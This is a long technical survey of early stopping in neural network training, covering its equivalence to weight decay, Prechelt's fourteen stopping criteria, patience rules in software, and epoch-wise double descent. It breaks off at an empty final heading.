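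At step 175 in the three-component example, the penalty weights are 0, 0.0021 and 0.0057 for the singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary weight decay would use one value for all three, such as $1/175 \approx 0.0057$. Stopping therefore puts a smaller penalty on the directions that the data determine well. The match between stopping and a penalty is exact only if the equation is linear, the iteration starts from zero and the step size is no larger than $1/\sigma_1^2$. The number of steps must also be fixed in advance, because otherwise the penalty depends on the noise.

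For neural networks, the match between stopping early and adding a penalty can only be approximate. Sjöberg and Ljung, in *Overtraining, Regularization, and Searching for Minimum with Application to Neural Networks*, found that the two have "more or less identical properties". They presented a first version at a conference on adaptive systems in 1992 and published the full paper in a control journal in 1995. Amari and colleagues describe the calculation as linking the number of efficiently used parameters to the penalty weight when a penalty is added, and to the number of iterations when training is stopped. It is a large-sample result, so it holds where the error function is close to quadratic. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while stopping leaves them closer to their initial values, so the two methods agree only if training starts from small weights or the penalty measures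 the distance from the starting point.

Sjöberg and Ljung considered it useful to stop when the validation error no longer decreases, but warned that applying this criterion extensively can produce an unregularised estimate for the training and validation data combined. As a user bases more decisions on the validation set, the weights adapt more to it, and it becomes less useful for detecting overfitting.

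Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, compared penalties, early stopping, choosing a smaller network and adding noise during training, and found close similarities between them. He stressed that the number of iterations in early stopping is analogous to the penalty weight in weight decay. For a quadratic error function, the analogy follows from comparing Landweber's and Tikhonov's filters, with the curvature in each direction in place of $\sigma^2$.

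Although the methods are so similar, Bishop recommended penalties for most practical applications, whereas others read the experiments of Finnoff and colleagues as favouring early stopping. Penalties have the advantage of defining a minimum that does not depend on how an algorithm reaches it, while the result of early stopping depends on the initial weights, the step size and the algorithm. However, a single training run passes through a range of stopping points, whereas penalties normally require a new run for each penalty weight.

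### How close the match is

None of these results bounds how much worse one method can be than the other. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) gave such a bound for linear regression in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*. They let the step size shrink towards zero, so that only the total training time $t = \omega k$ matters, and compared stopping at time $t$ with ridge regression at penalty weight $1/t$.

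The comparison works direction by direction. Let $u = t\sigma^2$. Stopping leaves a fraction $e^{-u}$ of the true component unrecovered, and ridge regression leaves $1/(1+u)$, which is never smaller. Stopping therefore never has the larger bias. It does let more noise through, and the ratio of the two variances is

$$\left[\frac{(1 - e^{-u})(1+u)}{u}\right]^2.$$

This ratio peaks at about 1.69, near $u = 1.8$, so the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time, for any inputs and any true weights.

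Matching $t$ to the penalty weight in this way is not entirely fair, because each method may do better at another setting. Ali and colleagues also compared the methods at their best settings, averaging over random true weights that are equally large in every direction. Ridge regression is optimal in this case, and stopping has at most 1.22 times its error. In the three-component example, the two methods are much closer, at 1.18 against 1.16.

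There is no similar limit in the other direction. Suppose a problem has one component of size 10 with singular value 1, and 100 components of size zero with singular value 0.1. The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1. Ridge regression needs a strong penalty to suppress the noise in the 100 zero components, but this penalty also shrinks the large one. With the best penalty, its expected squared error in the predicted readings is 0.151. Gradient descent with small steps recovers the large component before it fits much of the noise in the others, and its error at the best stopping time is 0.014.

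In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this asymmetry for inputs drawn at random. On every problem where the linear model is correct, gradient descent stopped at a comparable point is at most a constant factor worse than ridge regression. On some of these problems, ridge regression with the best possible penalty is worse than stopped gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. The two methods are therefore not equivalent in linear regression.

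*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), by the same two researchers and other colleagues, studies logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each of two classes, in models with more weights than training examples. Such a model can usually classify every training example correctly. Once it does, scaling up its weights always reduces the training error further, so gradient descent never reaches a minimum and the weights grow without limit. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the penalty for each wrong prediction on new data becomes arbitrarily large.

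If training continues indefinitely, the expected logarithmic loss on new examples goes to infinity. With suitable early stopping, it approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. On some problems, a model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible misclassification rate, while a stopped one needs only polynomially many. This benefit is much larger than in the large-sample setting of Amari and colleagues, where stopping at the best time helped only as much as removing half a parameter. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also bound the distance and the angle between the stopped weights and those obtained with an explicit penalty, so part of the correspondence between early stopping and weight decay carries over to logistic regression.

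## Prechelt's comparison of fourteen stopping criteria

Most introductions to neural networks in the 1990s drew the validation error as a smooth curve that falls once and then rises. If the error behaved this way, a user could stop training at the first increase and go back one step. In 1998, Prechelt printed this idealised curve next to a real one that he had recorded while training a network with two hidden layers of four units each to identify types of glass from their chemical composition.

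Severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. By then the validation error had gone through 16 local minima, four of which were lower than any earlier error. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the best one at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping shortly after epoch 45 would have found the best weights, but it would have taken about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by only 1.1 per cent.

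Prechelt expected the same 1.1 per cent improvement on new examples, on the grounds that the validation error is an unbiased estimate of the generalisation error. But he picked epoch 205 for its low error on just 54 validation examples, so the real gain was probably somewhat smaller.

Baldi and Chauvin had found that the error curve of a linear network can have several minima. Prechelt gives further reasons why the validation error curve is jagged in multilayer networks. Training algorithms take finite steps, which can change the bias abruptly, and a change in the weights can have very different effects in different places. The validation set is also too small to measure the error exactly.

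Other curves differed from the glass curve, and some never fell below their first minimum. The only common feature Prechelt noticed was that the first minimum and the later ones did not differ hugely in height, although they could be many epochs apart. Choosing when to stop therefore meant deciding how much extra training a small improvement was worth.

### Three families of criteria

Prechelt compared three families of rules, which he calls stopping criteria. All of them divide training into strips of five epochs and check the validation error at the end of each strip. Let $E_{va}(t)$ be the validation error after epoch $t$, and let $E_{opt}(t)$ be the lowest validation error up to that point. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest one:

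$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The first family, $GL_\alpha$, stops training as soon as the generalisation loss exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.

The third family, $UP_s$, stops training when the validation error has risen in $s$ successive strips, however small the increases are. This is useful when the user prunes the network during training, because removing weights can keep the error far above its earlier minimum for a long time, and a GL criterion would then stop training at once.

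The second family also takes the training error into account. Prechelt assumed that a network is more likely to recover from a rise in validation error while its training error is still falling quickly. He measured the training progress over a strip of $k = 5$ epochs by comparing the average training error in the strip with the lowest one:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right),$$

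where the minimum is over the same five epochs. The criterion $PQ_\alpha$ stops training when $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$. The generalisation loss is in per cent and the progress in thousandths, so the thresholds have no simple interpretation.

In the following example, the validation error falls, rises twice and then reaches a new minimum.

| Epoch | Validation error | Lowest so far | GL | Successive rises |
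|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.179 | 0.176 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0 | 0 |

$GL_2$ and $UP_2$ both stop training at epoch 25. $GL_5$ allows a loss of up to 5 per cent, so training continues and reaches a new minimum of 0.174. $UP_3$ also continues, because the fall at epoch 30 resets its count. The new minimum is 1.1 per cent lower than the old one, coincidentally the same gain as on the glass data.

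Whether a PQ criterion stops training at epoch 25 also depends on the training error. Suppose the last five training errors were 0.150, 0.149, 0.148, 0.147 and 0.146. Their average, 0.148, is 13.7 parts per thousand above the minimum, so $P = 13.7$ and the quotient is $2.84/13.7 = 0.21$. Prechelt's PQ thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 3, so none of these criteria would stop training here. If the training error had fallen only a tenth as fast, from 0.1464 to 0.1460, $P$ would be 1.37 and the quotient 2.07, so training would stop with a threshold of 2 but not with a threshold of 3.

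The order of the errors within a strip does not affect $P$, so a training error that rises from 0.146 to 0.150 also counts as progress of 13.7. Prechelt intended this, because many algorithms sometimes take too large a step and temporarily worsen the fit, and he did not want to stop training in such an unstable phase.

None of the criteria is guaranteed to stop training, so Prechelt also ended it when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs. Whichever rule ends training, the user keeps the weights with the lowest validation error so far, which requires storing only one extra copy of the weights. In the example, $GL_2$ stops at epoch 25 but returns the weights from epoch 15.

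### The 1,296 training runs

Prechelt took 12 problems from Proben1, a benchmark collection he compiled in 1994. They all use real data and have 214 to 7,200 examples each. Nine are classification tasks, such as diagnosing tumours, approving credit cards and predicting whether a horse with colic will survive. The other three are regression tasks, such as predicting the energy consumption of a building.

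For each problem, he divided the examples in three different ways into a training set (50 per cent), a validation set (25 per cent) and a test set (25 per cent). He trained each of 12 network designs three times on each of the 36 resulting data sets, for a total of 1,296 runs. Six designs had one hidden layer, with 2 to 32 units, and six had two hidden layers, with up to 16 units in the first and 8 in the second. Two of the three runs used linear output units, and the third used output units that limit their values to a fixed range.

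Prechelt applied all 14 criteria to every run and noted where each would have stopped it. Since every criterion used the same validation curves, differences in their results could not come from lucky starting weights. In 1.5 per cent of the 18,144 results, training reached the limit of 3,000 epochs before the criterion was met.

Prechelt trained the networks with RPROP, a fast variant of backpropagation that keeps a separate step size for each weight. With his settings, the step size grows by 10 per cent when the gradient for that weight keeps its sign, and halves when the sign changes. RPROP needs little tuning, which removed the temptation to adjust settings until the test error looked good. But it uses only the sign of the gradient, so the filter factors of Landweber iteration do not describe it even for a linear network.

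Prechelt never trained on the validation examples, because he wanted to measure only the effect of the criteria. For real applications, he recommends using the validation set to find a reasonable training time and then training again from scratch on all the examples. For the glass problem, this would increase the number of training examples by half. The best stopping time for the smaller set may not be the best for the larger one, and no validation examples would be left to check it.

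### What longer training gained

The table lists the criteria from fastest to slowest. The second and third columns are relative to $GL_2$. The fourth compares each criterion's test error with that of the best criterion in the same run, the one that found the lowest validation error soonest. The last column gives the share of runs in which a criterion found that lowest validation error.

| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Test error above best criterion | Found the lowest validation error |
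|---|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 5.5% | 59% |
| $GL_1$ | 0.82 | 1.010 | 4.4% | 68% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 3.4% | 72% |
| $UP_3$ | 1.26 | 1.003 | 2.6% | 63% |
| $PQ_{0.5}$ | 1.33 | 1.002 | 2.7% | 66% |
| $GL_3$ | 1.45 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 75% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 2.0% | 67% |
| $PQ_{0.75}$ | 1.61 | 0.998 | 2.1% | 68% |
| $PQ_1$ | 1.80 | 0.994 | 1.8% | 70% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 2.1% | 77% |
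| $UP_6$ | 2.38 | 0.990 | 1.2% | 74% |
| $PQ_2$ | 2.51 | 0.990 | 1.2% | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 0.9% | 80% |
| $UP_8$ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 1.0% | 76% |

Prechelt's main result is that replacing $UP_2$ with $PQ_3$, the criterion at the other end of the table, lowers the test error by about 4 per cent but takes about four times as much training.

Most of that gain comes from the first small increase in training time. Moving from $UP_2$ to $GL_2$ takes about 30 per cent more training and lowers the test error by 2.3 per cent. Moving from $GL_2$ to $PQ_3$ triples the training time and lowers the error by a further 1.2 per cent. Stopping at the second successive rise in validation error, as $UP_2$ does, therefore saves little time compared with slightly slower criteria.

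With the slower criteria, much of the training comes after the best epoch. This share is about a fifth for $UP_2$, measured from the best epoch found, while training with $PQ_3$ lasts on average about three times as long as it takes to reach that epoch. Some of this extra training is unavoidable, since nobody can recognise a minimum until the validation error has risen again.

The shares in the last column include only minima that at least one of the 14 criteria found. The table would omit any new low in validation error reached after all of them had stopped. For the lowest possible error regardless of time, Prechelt suggests using an extreme criterion such as $GL_{50}$, or waiting until criteria with high thresholds from all three families are met.

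### Choosing a criterion

From these results Prechelt derived three rules:

1. Use a fast criterion unless an improvement of around 4 per cent is worth around four times the training.
2. To have the best chance of finding a good solution, use a GL criterion.
3. To get the best solutions on average, use a PQ criterion if the network overfits very little, and a UP criterion otherwise.

The second and third rules differ because GL criteria miss the best minimum less often than other criteria of similar speed, but their test error increases more when they do. $GL_5$ missed it in 23 per cent of runs. Its average test error was 2.1 per cent above that of the best criterion, which works out at about 9 per cent in the runs where it missed. $UP_6$ missed it in 26 per cent of runs, but its test error in those runs was only about 5 per cent too high. The GL family therefore suits someone who trains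 several networks and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, because they can discard the bad runs. For someone who trains only once, Prechelt considers $UP_3$, $UP_4$ and $UP_6$ the best compromises.

These preferences rest on small differences, and the table's two measures of test error rank $GL_2$ and $UP_3$ in opposite orders. On average, the test error of $UP_3$ is 0.3 per cent higher than that of $GL_2$, but it is 2.6 per cent above that of the best criterion in each run, compared with 3.4 per cent for $GL_2$. Both measures are averages of ratios, so a few runs in which one criterion fails badly can change them considerably. A criterion's family matters less than how late it stops training, and Prechelt himself concluded that any systematic differences between the families are insignificant.

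### How far the results apply

Prechelt repeated the analysis on subsets of the data, such as only the small or only the large networks, and generally found the same pattern. The main exception was networks with very few hidden units, for which PQ criteria gave a better trade-off between training time and generalisation error than the other two families. Such networks hardly overfit, so a rise in validation error is a less useful guide to when to stop, and it helps to consider training progress as well.

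The building problem caused more serious difficulties. Prechelt reports that all the GL criteria had "huge problems" with it, while the slower UP and PQ criteria coped well. He does not explain why. One of the problem's three data sets kept the examples in chronological order, so the network had to predict energy consumption for a later period than the one it had trained on. Perhaps the weather and the use of the building changed over the months, so that the validation error could rise by more than 5 per cent and still recover later. This matters for forecasting, where a chronological split is often the only realistic one.

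Fast criteria made the training time more predictable, and slow ones made the quality of the solution slightly more predictable. Training time varied especially widely between problems under the PQ criteria. The average result, a 4 per cent gain for four times the training, is therefore a poor guide to any particular problem.

All the runs used RPROP, which updates the weights once per epoch. Prechelt did not recommend it for large training sets. Most neural network training today updates the weights after each small batch of examples, which adds random fluctuations to the validation curve. Prechelt expected similar results with other algorithms that rarely take extreme steps, and with other problems of similar size and difficulty, though he called this speculation.

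Prechelt's largest networks had 32 hidden units, and he never trained for more than 3,000 epochs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about much larger networks, whose test error can fall a second time late in training.

### From UP criteria to patience

Current software mostly uses a rule that Prechelt did not test. The user sets a number called the patience, and training stops when the validation error has not reached a new minimum for that many epochs.

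The term "patience" is older than Prechelt's papers. *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1989) described a network that starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time. When the error had not fallen significantly for a number of training cycles set by a "patience" parameter, the program checked whether the result was good enough and, if not, added another unit. The rule used the training error to detect that training had stalled. Prechelt cites the paper as an example of growing a network but does not mention its patience parameter.

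Patience later became a stopping rule based on validation error. In the online *Deep Learning Tutorials*, training initially had a patience of 10,000 examples, and each new minimum of the validation error could extend it. One version multiplies the time of the latest minimum by a constant to set the minimum length of training. With a constant of 2, a minimum at epoch 100 keeps training going until at least epoch 200, so the waiting time grows with the length of the run. On average, $PQ_1$ also trained for about twice as long as it took to reach the best epoch.

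A patience rule resembles a UP criterion, but it compares each error with the lowest so far instead of the previous one. In the six-value example, a patience of two checks stops training at the same point as $UP_2$. But if the errors after the minimum of 0.176 alternate between 0.180 and 0.179, $UP_2$ never stops training, because the error never rises twice in a row, while a patience of four stops it after four checks. A single large rise can trigger a GL criterion, but not a patience rule that waits for two or more checks.

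Keras, a widely used neural network library, has a patience rule called *EarlyStopping* (unrelated to the inverse problems package of the same name). Its default patience is 0, so training stops at the first epoch without improvement. The glass curve is evidence against this naive rule. By default, Keras also keeps the weights from the last epoch rather than the best one.

If the six validation errors in the example came from successive epochs, Keras's default settings would stop training at the fourth and return a network with an error of 0.179. With a patience of 2, training would stop at the fifth and return a network with an error of 0.181. Prechelt's procedure always returns the weights with the lowest validation error so far, which is 0.176 in both cases, but Keras does this only if the user switches on `restore_best_weights`. A patience of 3 would be enough to reach 0.174. Users can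 also set a minimum improvement that counts as progress, and a number of initial epochs to ignore.

Other programs wait much longer by default. *Decoupling candidate dual AGN from chance superpositions in the GOTHIC survey* (2026) uses YOLOv11, a network that locates objects in images, to search for galaxies with two active centres. The standard YOLOv11 software has a patience of 50 epochs. In one run, the best weights came at epoch 212 and training stopped at epoch 293, 38 per cent later than necessary. That is a moderate waste by the standards of Prechelt's criteria.

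The paper attributes the gap of 81 epochs to small fluctuations that restarted the count. But under a strict patience rule, only a new best value restarts the count, and training stops exactly 50 epochs after the last such value. The program must therefore have used a different measure, or a different definition of improvement, to restart the count than to identify the reported best epoch. A user needs to know which quantity the program is monitoring, even when the rule is simple.

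### Recent tests and alternatives

Validation takes a lot of computation for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because each check runs a very large model on all the validation examples. *GradES* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids these checks when adapting trained transformers to new tasks. It freezes each weight matrix once its gradient changes very little, while the others continue to learn. Training was 1.57 to 7.22 times faster, and average accuracy on language tasks was 1.2 per cent higher. The method resembles Prechelt's rule of ending training when progress falls below 0.1, but it stops parts of the network individually.

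*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) offers an explanation for why a few epochs are often enough to adapt a language model. Such a model starts close to the desired result, and the theory tracks a source of error that accumulates as training continues. But users cannot calculate the theory's optimal stopping time in practice, so they still need a rule such as patience.

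Researchers have also recently examined which measure of validation error to monitor. Prechelt used squared error for both training and stopping. Today's classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability the network gives the correct class. This loss combines two kinds of error. Calibration error arises when the stated probabilities are systematically wrong, for example when only 80 per cent of the predictions made with 95 per cent confidence are correct. Refinement error arises when the network does not separate the classes well enough.

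*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) points out that the epoch with the lowest validation loss generally minimises neither calibration error nor the error that remains after calibration. Calibration is easy to repair after training by rescaling the network's outputs with a single number. The proposed method therefore rescales the outputs at every check, uses the resulting loss to decide when to stop, and calibrates the final network. In experiments with several network designs and types of data, this gave a lower test loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss.

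The choice of measure also affects how well patience works. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared stopping with a patience of 20 epochs against training for all epochs and choosing the best weights afterwards. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on two image datasets. For each run, they measured how far the test result of the chosen weights fell short of the best test result at any epoch.

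The table shows some of the results for the tabular datasets after training with cross-entropy loss. Each figure is the 95th percentile of the shortfall, so one run in twenty had a larger shortfall. Macro-F1 weights rare and common classes equally.

| Goal | Measure monitored | Chosen after full run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
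| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

After a full run, choosing the weights by the metric used in the final evaluation worked best. When patience was used to stop training, that metric was a worse guide than the loss, probably because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong. Accuracy can stay level for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling, and Apicella and colleagues do not count a tie as an improvement.

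For the image networks trained on cross-entropy, the shortfall depended heavily on which measure was monitored and little on patience. With accuracy as the goal, monitoring accuracy gave a shortfall of 3.0 per cent with patience and 1.8 per cent after a full run, while monitoring cross-entropy gave 18.3 per cent in both cases. A few confidently wrong predictions can raise the average loss while accuracy is still improving, so the loss may reach its minimum long before accuracy peaks.

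These shortfalls are somewhat exaggerated, because the best test result at any epoch is partly luck. The patience was also very short compared with the maximum of 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues did not try other values. Their results mostly agree with Prechelt's finding that waiting longer helps, but not always. A longer run offers more good weights to choose from, but also more chances to choose bad ones. When they trained on cross-entropy but judged accuracy by C-Loss, which is less sensitive to extreme errors, the shortfall on the data tables was 19.3 per cent after a full run and 16.3 per cent with patience.

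Apicella and colleagues did not test transformers, but they varied the size of the networks for tabular data from 0.3 to 50 weights per training example. Larger networks had a bigger shortfall on some data sets and a smaller one on others, and on the rest size made hardly any difference.

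## Caruana, Lawrence and Giles on why large networks can be stopped early

In the 1990s, many neural network users believed that a network with too many hidden units would generalise poorly, because it would have enough weights to memorise its training examples. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested this belief on networks with up to 800 hidden units, 25 times as many as in Prechelt's largest network. With early stopping, the oversized networks usually did about as well as smaller ones, and sometimes better.

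Some users had already suspected this. In 1991, Martin and Pittman reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped it to recognise hand-printed letters and digits. In a 1993 conference tutorial on the question, Caruana suggested that backpropagation "ignores excess parameters".

### Oversized networks without a stopping rule

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a task whose best possible solution they knew. A "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights computed the outputs for random inputs, and "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units learned from these examples. A student needed only 10 hidden units to be able, in principle, to copy the teacher exactly.

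Yet the larger students generalised better. On average over ten runs, the best size was 30 hidden units with 200 training examples, and 40 with 2,000 or 20,000. A student with 30 hidden units has 661 weights, more than three for each of the 200 examples.

The reason seems to be that backpropagation never found the perfect solution, and extra units made it easier to find a good one. Lawrence and colleagues say they would have expected the larger students to do worse if training had brought the 10-unit students to zero error. With 2,000 examples, the larger students' advantage also shrank when the researchers compared the best runs instead of the averages.

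In a second test, networks with 6 to 14 hidden units learned to identify ten people from 50 photographs. The largest network did best on new photographs, although it had 18,210 weights, or 364 per training image. Lawrence and colleagues used no validation set or penalty in either test, but they ended every run after a fixed number of updates, which may have worked as a mild form of early stopping.

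They fitted a network with 50 hidden units to 21 noisy points from a sine wave and got a smooth curve, whereas a polynomial of order 20 fitted the points closely but was far off between them. With only six points, however, a network with three hidden units overfitted.

### Seven problems with early stopping

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles compared network sizes on seven problems:

- pronouncing English text (NETtalk)
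- computing the parity of 7 bits
- computing the parity of 12 bits
- controlling a robot arm
- two tasks that used sonar data from a robot in the corridors of Carnegie Mellon University
- steering a car from camera images

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that the networks could overfit. Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, giving it about 500 to 100,000 weights. For most tasks and network sizes, they trained well past the best stopping point and so could see the whole error curve.

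Networks that were too large did worse than smaller ones on only three problems, the two sonar tasks and the steering task. The differences were so small that Caruana and colleagues needed many runs to confirm them statistically. Making a network slightly too small hurt performance more than making it far too large.

Some of the small networks unexpectedly overtrained considerably on NETtalk, so a user who limits the size of a network may still need to stop its training early.

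### Large networks pass close to smaller ones

To explain these results, Caruana and colleagues compared what networks of different sizes had learned on NETtalk. They measured the squared difference between two networks' predictions on a large set of test cases. They could not compare the weights directly, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights.

They first trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved each one at the point where it generalised best. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared it with all six saved networks after every epoch. The 800-unit network came closest to the 10-unit network first, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. Afterwards it moved away from them all.

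If this pattern holds generally, a large network passes near the function that a network of the best size would have learned, and early stopping can halt training there. Caruana and colleagues suggest that training reaches simpler functions first because the weights start small and need many updates to become large, and networks with small weights compute simpler functions.

The squared differences between the 800-unit network and the saved networks were about 200 to 400, while the squared error against the correct answers was about 1,600. Taking the square roots of these figures puts the large network's distance from the saved networks at about 35 to 50 per cent of the networks' distance from the correct answers. The paths were therefore similar but far from identical. Caruana and colleagues also chose the saved networks with a large test set, which a user would not have, and they report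 this comparison only for NETtalk.

### Overfitting in one region but not another

Their second explanation is that overfitting can be local. They generated noisy data from a curve with a smooth left half and a right half that oscillates three times as fast:

$$y = \begin{cases} -\cos x + \text{noise}, & 0 \le x < \pi \\ \cos(3(x-\pi)) + \text{noise}, & \pi \le x \le 2\pi. \end{cases}$$

The left half had five data points and the right half had 15. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the left half well but was too simple for the right. A polynomial of order 10 did better on the right but overfitted the left, and no order suited both halves. Networks with 10 or 100 hidden units, trained with backpropagation, followed the oscillations on the right and stayed smooth on the left.

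This ability depended on the training algorithm. In ten trials at each network size, conjugate gradients reached a lower training error than backpropagation but often overfitted the left half of the curve once the network was large enough to fit the right. In inverse problems, too, conjugate gradients starts fitting noise sooner than Landweber iteration. If a network overfits one region before it has learned another, no single stopping time suits both. Caruana and colleagues made this comparison only on this small curve and do not report how conjugate gradients would have done with early stopping.

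Backpropagation typically produced smaller weights, which may explain the difference. Caruana and colleagues cite Peter Bartlett's theorem on classification networks with $l$ layers. If $A$ is a bound on the total size of the weights, the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting grows only as $A^{2l}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In a two-layer network, halving $A$ would cut that number by a factor of 16, however many weights the network has.

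### Stopping each task separately

A similar conflict arises when one network learns several tasks at once. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Caruana trained networks with a separate output for each task and a shared hidden layer. For example, a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia also learned to predict laboratory test results. Doctors would not have those results when they needed the risk prediction, but learning to predict them improved the hidden layer.

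Tasks do not all train or overtrain at the same rate. If one task reaches its lowest validation error at epoch 50 and another at epoch 400, any single stopping point is wrong for at least one of them. Caruana recommended letting training continue and saving a copy of the whole network whenever a task reaches its best performance. The user then takes each task's prediction from the copy saved for that task.

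These copies do not solve the problem completely, because the tasks share hidden units. A fast task that overtrains can cause a slower one to overtrain before it reaches its best point. Caruana therefore advised lowering the learning rate of the fast tasks, over several training runs if necessary, until most tasks peak at about the same time. He warned that multitask learning often hurts performance if early stopping "is not done correctly".

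### From simple functions to complex ones

Other researchers also found that networks learn in a particular order. Caruana and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which Weigend showed that backpropagation learns a problem's eigenvectors one after another, starting with the first. This matches the linear theory, in which the modes with the largest variance converge first. In 2019, Nakkiran, Kalimeris and others put the idea into the title of a paper, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights after each small batch of examples.)

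In the same year, Nakkiran and another group of colleagues showed that the validation error can fall again after it rises. Stopping when it rises may therefore end training too early, even though this seems justified if a network learns the simple, general patterns first and the noise last.

### When the test error falls twice

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers for much longer than most users would. In many of their experiments, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In some runs they added label noise by giving a fixed share of the training images, usually 10 to 20 per cent, a randomly chosen wrong label that stayed the same throughout training.

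With 20 per cent label noise, the test error fell throughout training in networks too small to fit the training set. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, it fell, rose until the network had fitted nearly all the training labels, and then fell again, a pattern Nakkiran and colleagues call epoch-wise double descent.

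They explain it with a quantity they call effective model complexity. For a training procedure $T$, this is the largest number $n$ of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly on average:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples}] \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 by rule of thumb. Longer training raises the number of examples a network can fit, and they hypothesise that extra complexity can do harm only when that number is close to the size of the training set. Informally, a network that can barely fit all the labels has to distort its predictions to fit the wrong ones, while a more complex network can fit them with less damage.

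Nakkiran and colleagues found epoch-wise double descent in every setting with 10 to 20 per cent label noise in which they looked for it, and in none of the settings without added noise. A related effect, in which the error peaks at a certain network size, sometimes appeared without noise. They think that noise is only a stand-in for anything that makes the labels hard for the network to fit. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) confirmed that network size also matters. With 20 per cent label noise, only networks wide enough to fit the training set showed the second fall in test error within 4,000 epochs.

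### How much noise makes early stopping a mistake

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked for the noise levels at which the second fall matters. They trained ResNet18 at several widths on CIFAR-10, with up to 10 per cent label noise, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the results at the standard width.

| Label noise | Course of the test error | Lowest test error |
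|---|---|---|
| None | Falls throughout | At the end |
| 2.5% to 5% | Falls, rises, falls again | At the end |
| 10% | Falls, rises, falls again | At the first minimum |

At 2.5 per cent noise, the rise was hardly larger than the random fluctuations. In a wider network, training to the end worked best at noise levels up to 7.5 per cent. These limits depend on the set-up. Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained ResNets with a different algorithm, found that training to the end could beat stopping at the first minimum even at 10 per cent noise.

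Stephenson and Lee explain the two thresholds with a linear model in which the fast components are noisy and the slow ones are clean. A simplified version has one component of each kind. The fast component has true size 1 and, once fully fitted, carries noise of variance $v$. The slow component has true size 0.5 and no noise, and training starts to recover it only after the fast one has converged. The expected squared error starts at 1.25.

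| Noise variance $v$ | First minimum | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Stopping at the first minimum avoids some of the noise in the fast component but leaves the slow one entirely unlearned. In this example, stopping there helps only if $v$ is greater than about 0.64. If the two components overlapped more in time, progress on the slow one would also hide the rise at low noise levels, which explains the lower threshold.

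Stephenson and Lee chose this pattern of noise because it produces double descent, so the model alone does not show that real networks work the same way. They therefore removed the finer details from the training images by keeping only the 100 largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images. The second fall disappeared, as the model predicts, but the network also became less accurate on new images.

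In another experiment, they trained the network normally and then replaced the weights of its last layer with an estimate of their fully converged values. This removed the rise in test error at every noise level they tried, up to 40 per cent, and gave a lower error than ordinary training whenever there was label noise. They regard the result as a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the error does not peak as the network passes the point where it fits all its training examples.

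In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) also disagree with that hypothesis. They attribute the effect to several bias-variance trade-offs that happen at different times and add up, much as in Baldi and Chauvin's linear networks. On this account, networks with fewer weights than examples can also show the effect. Adjusting the learning rates so that the trade-offs coincide removes the effect.

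### What remains of the advice to stop at the first rise

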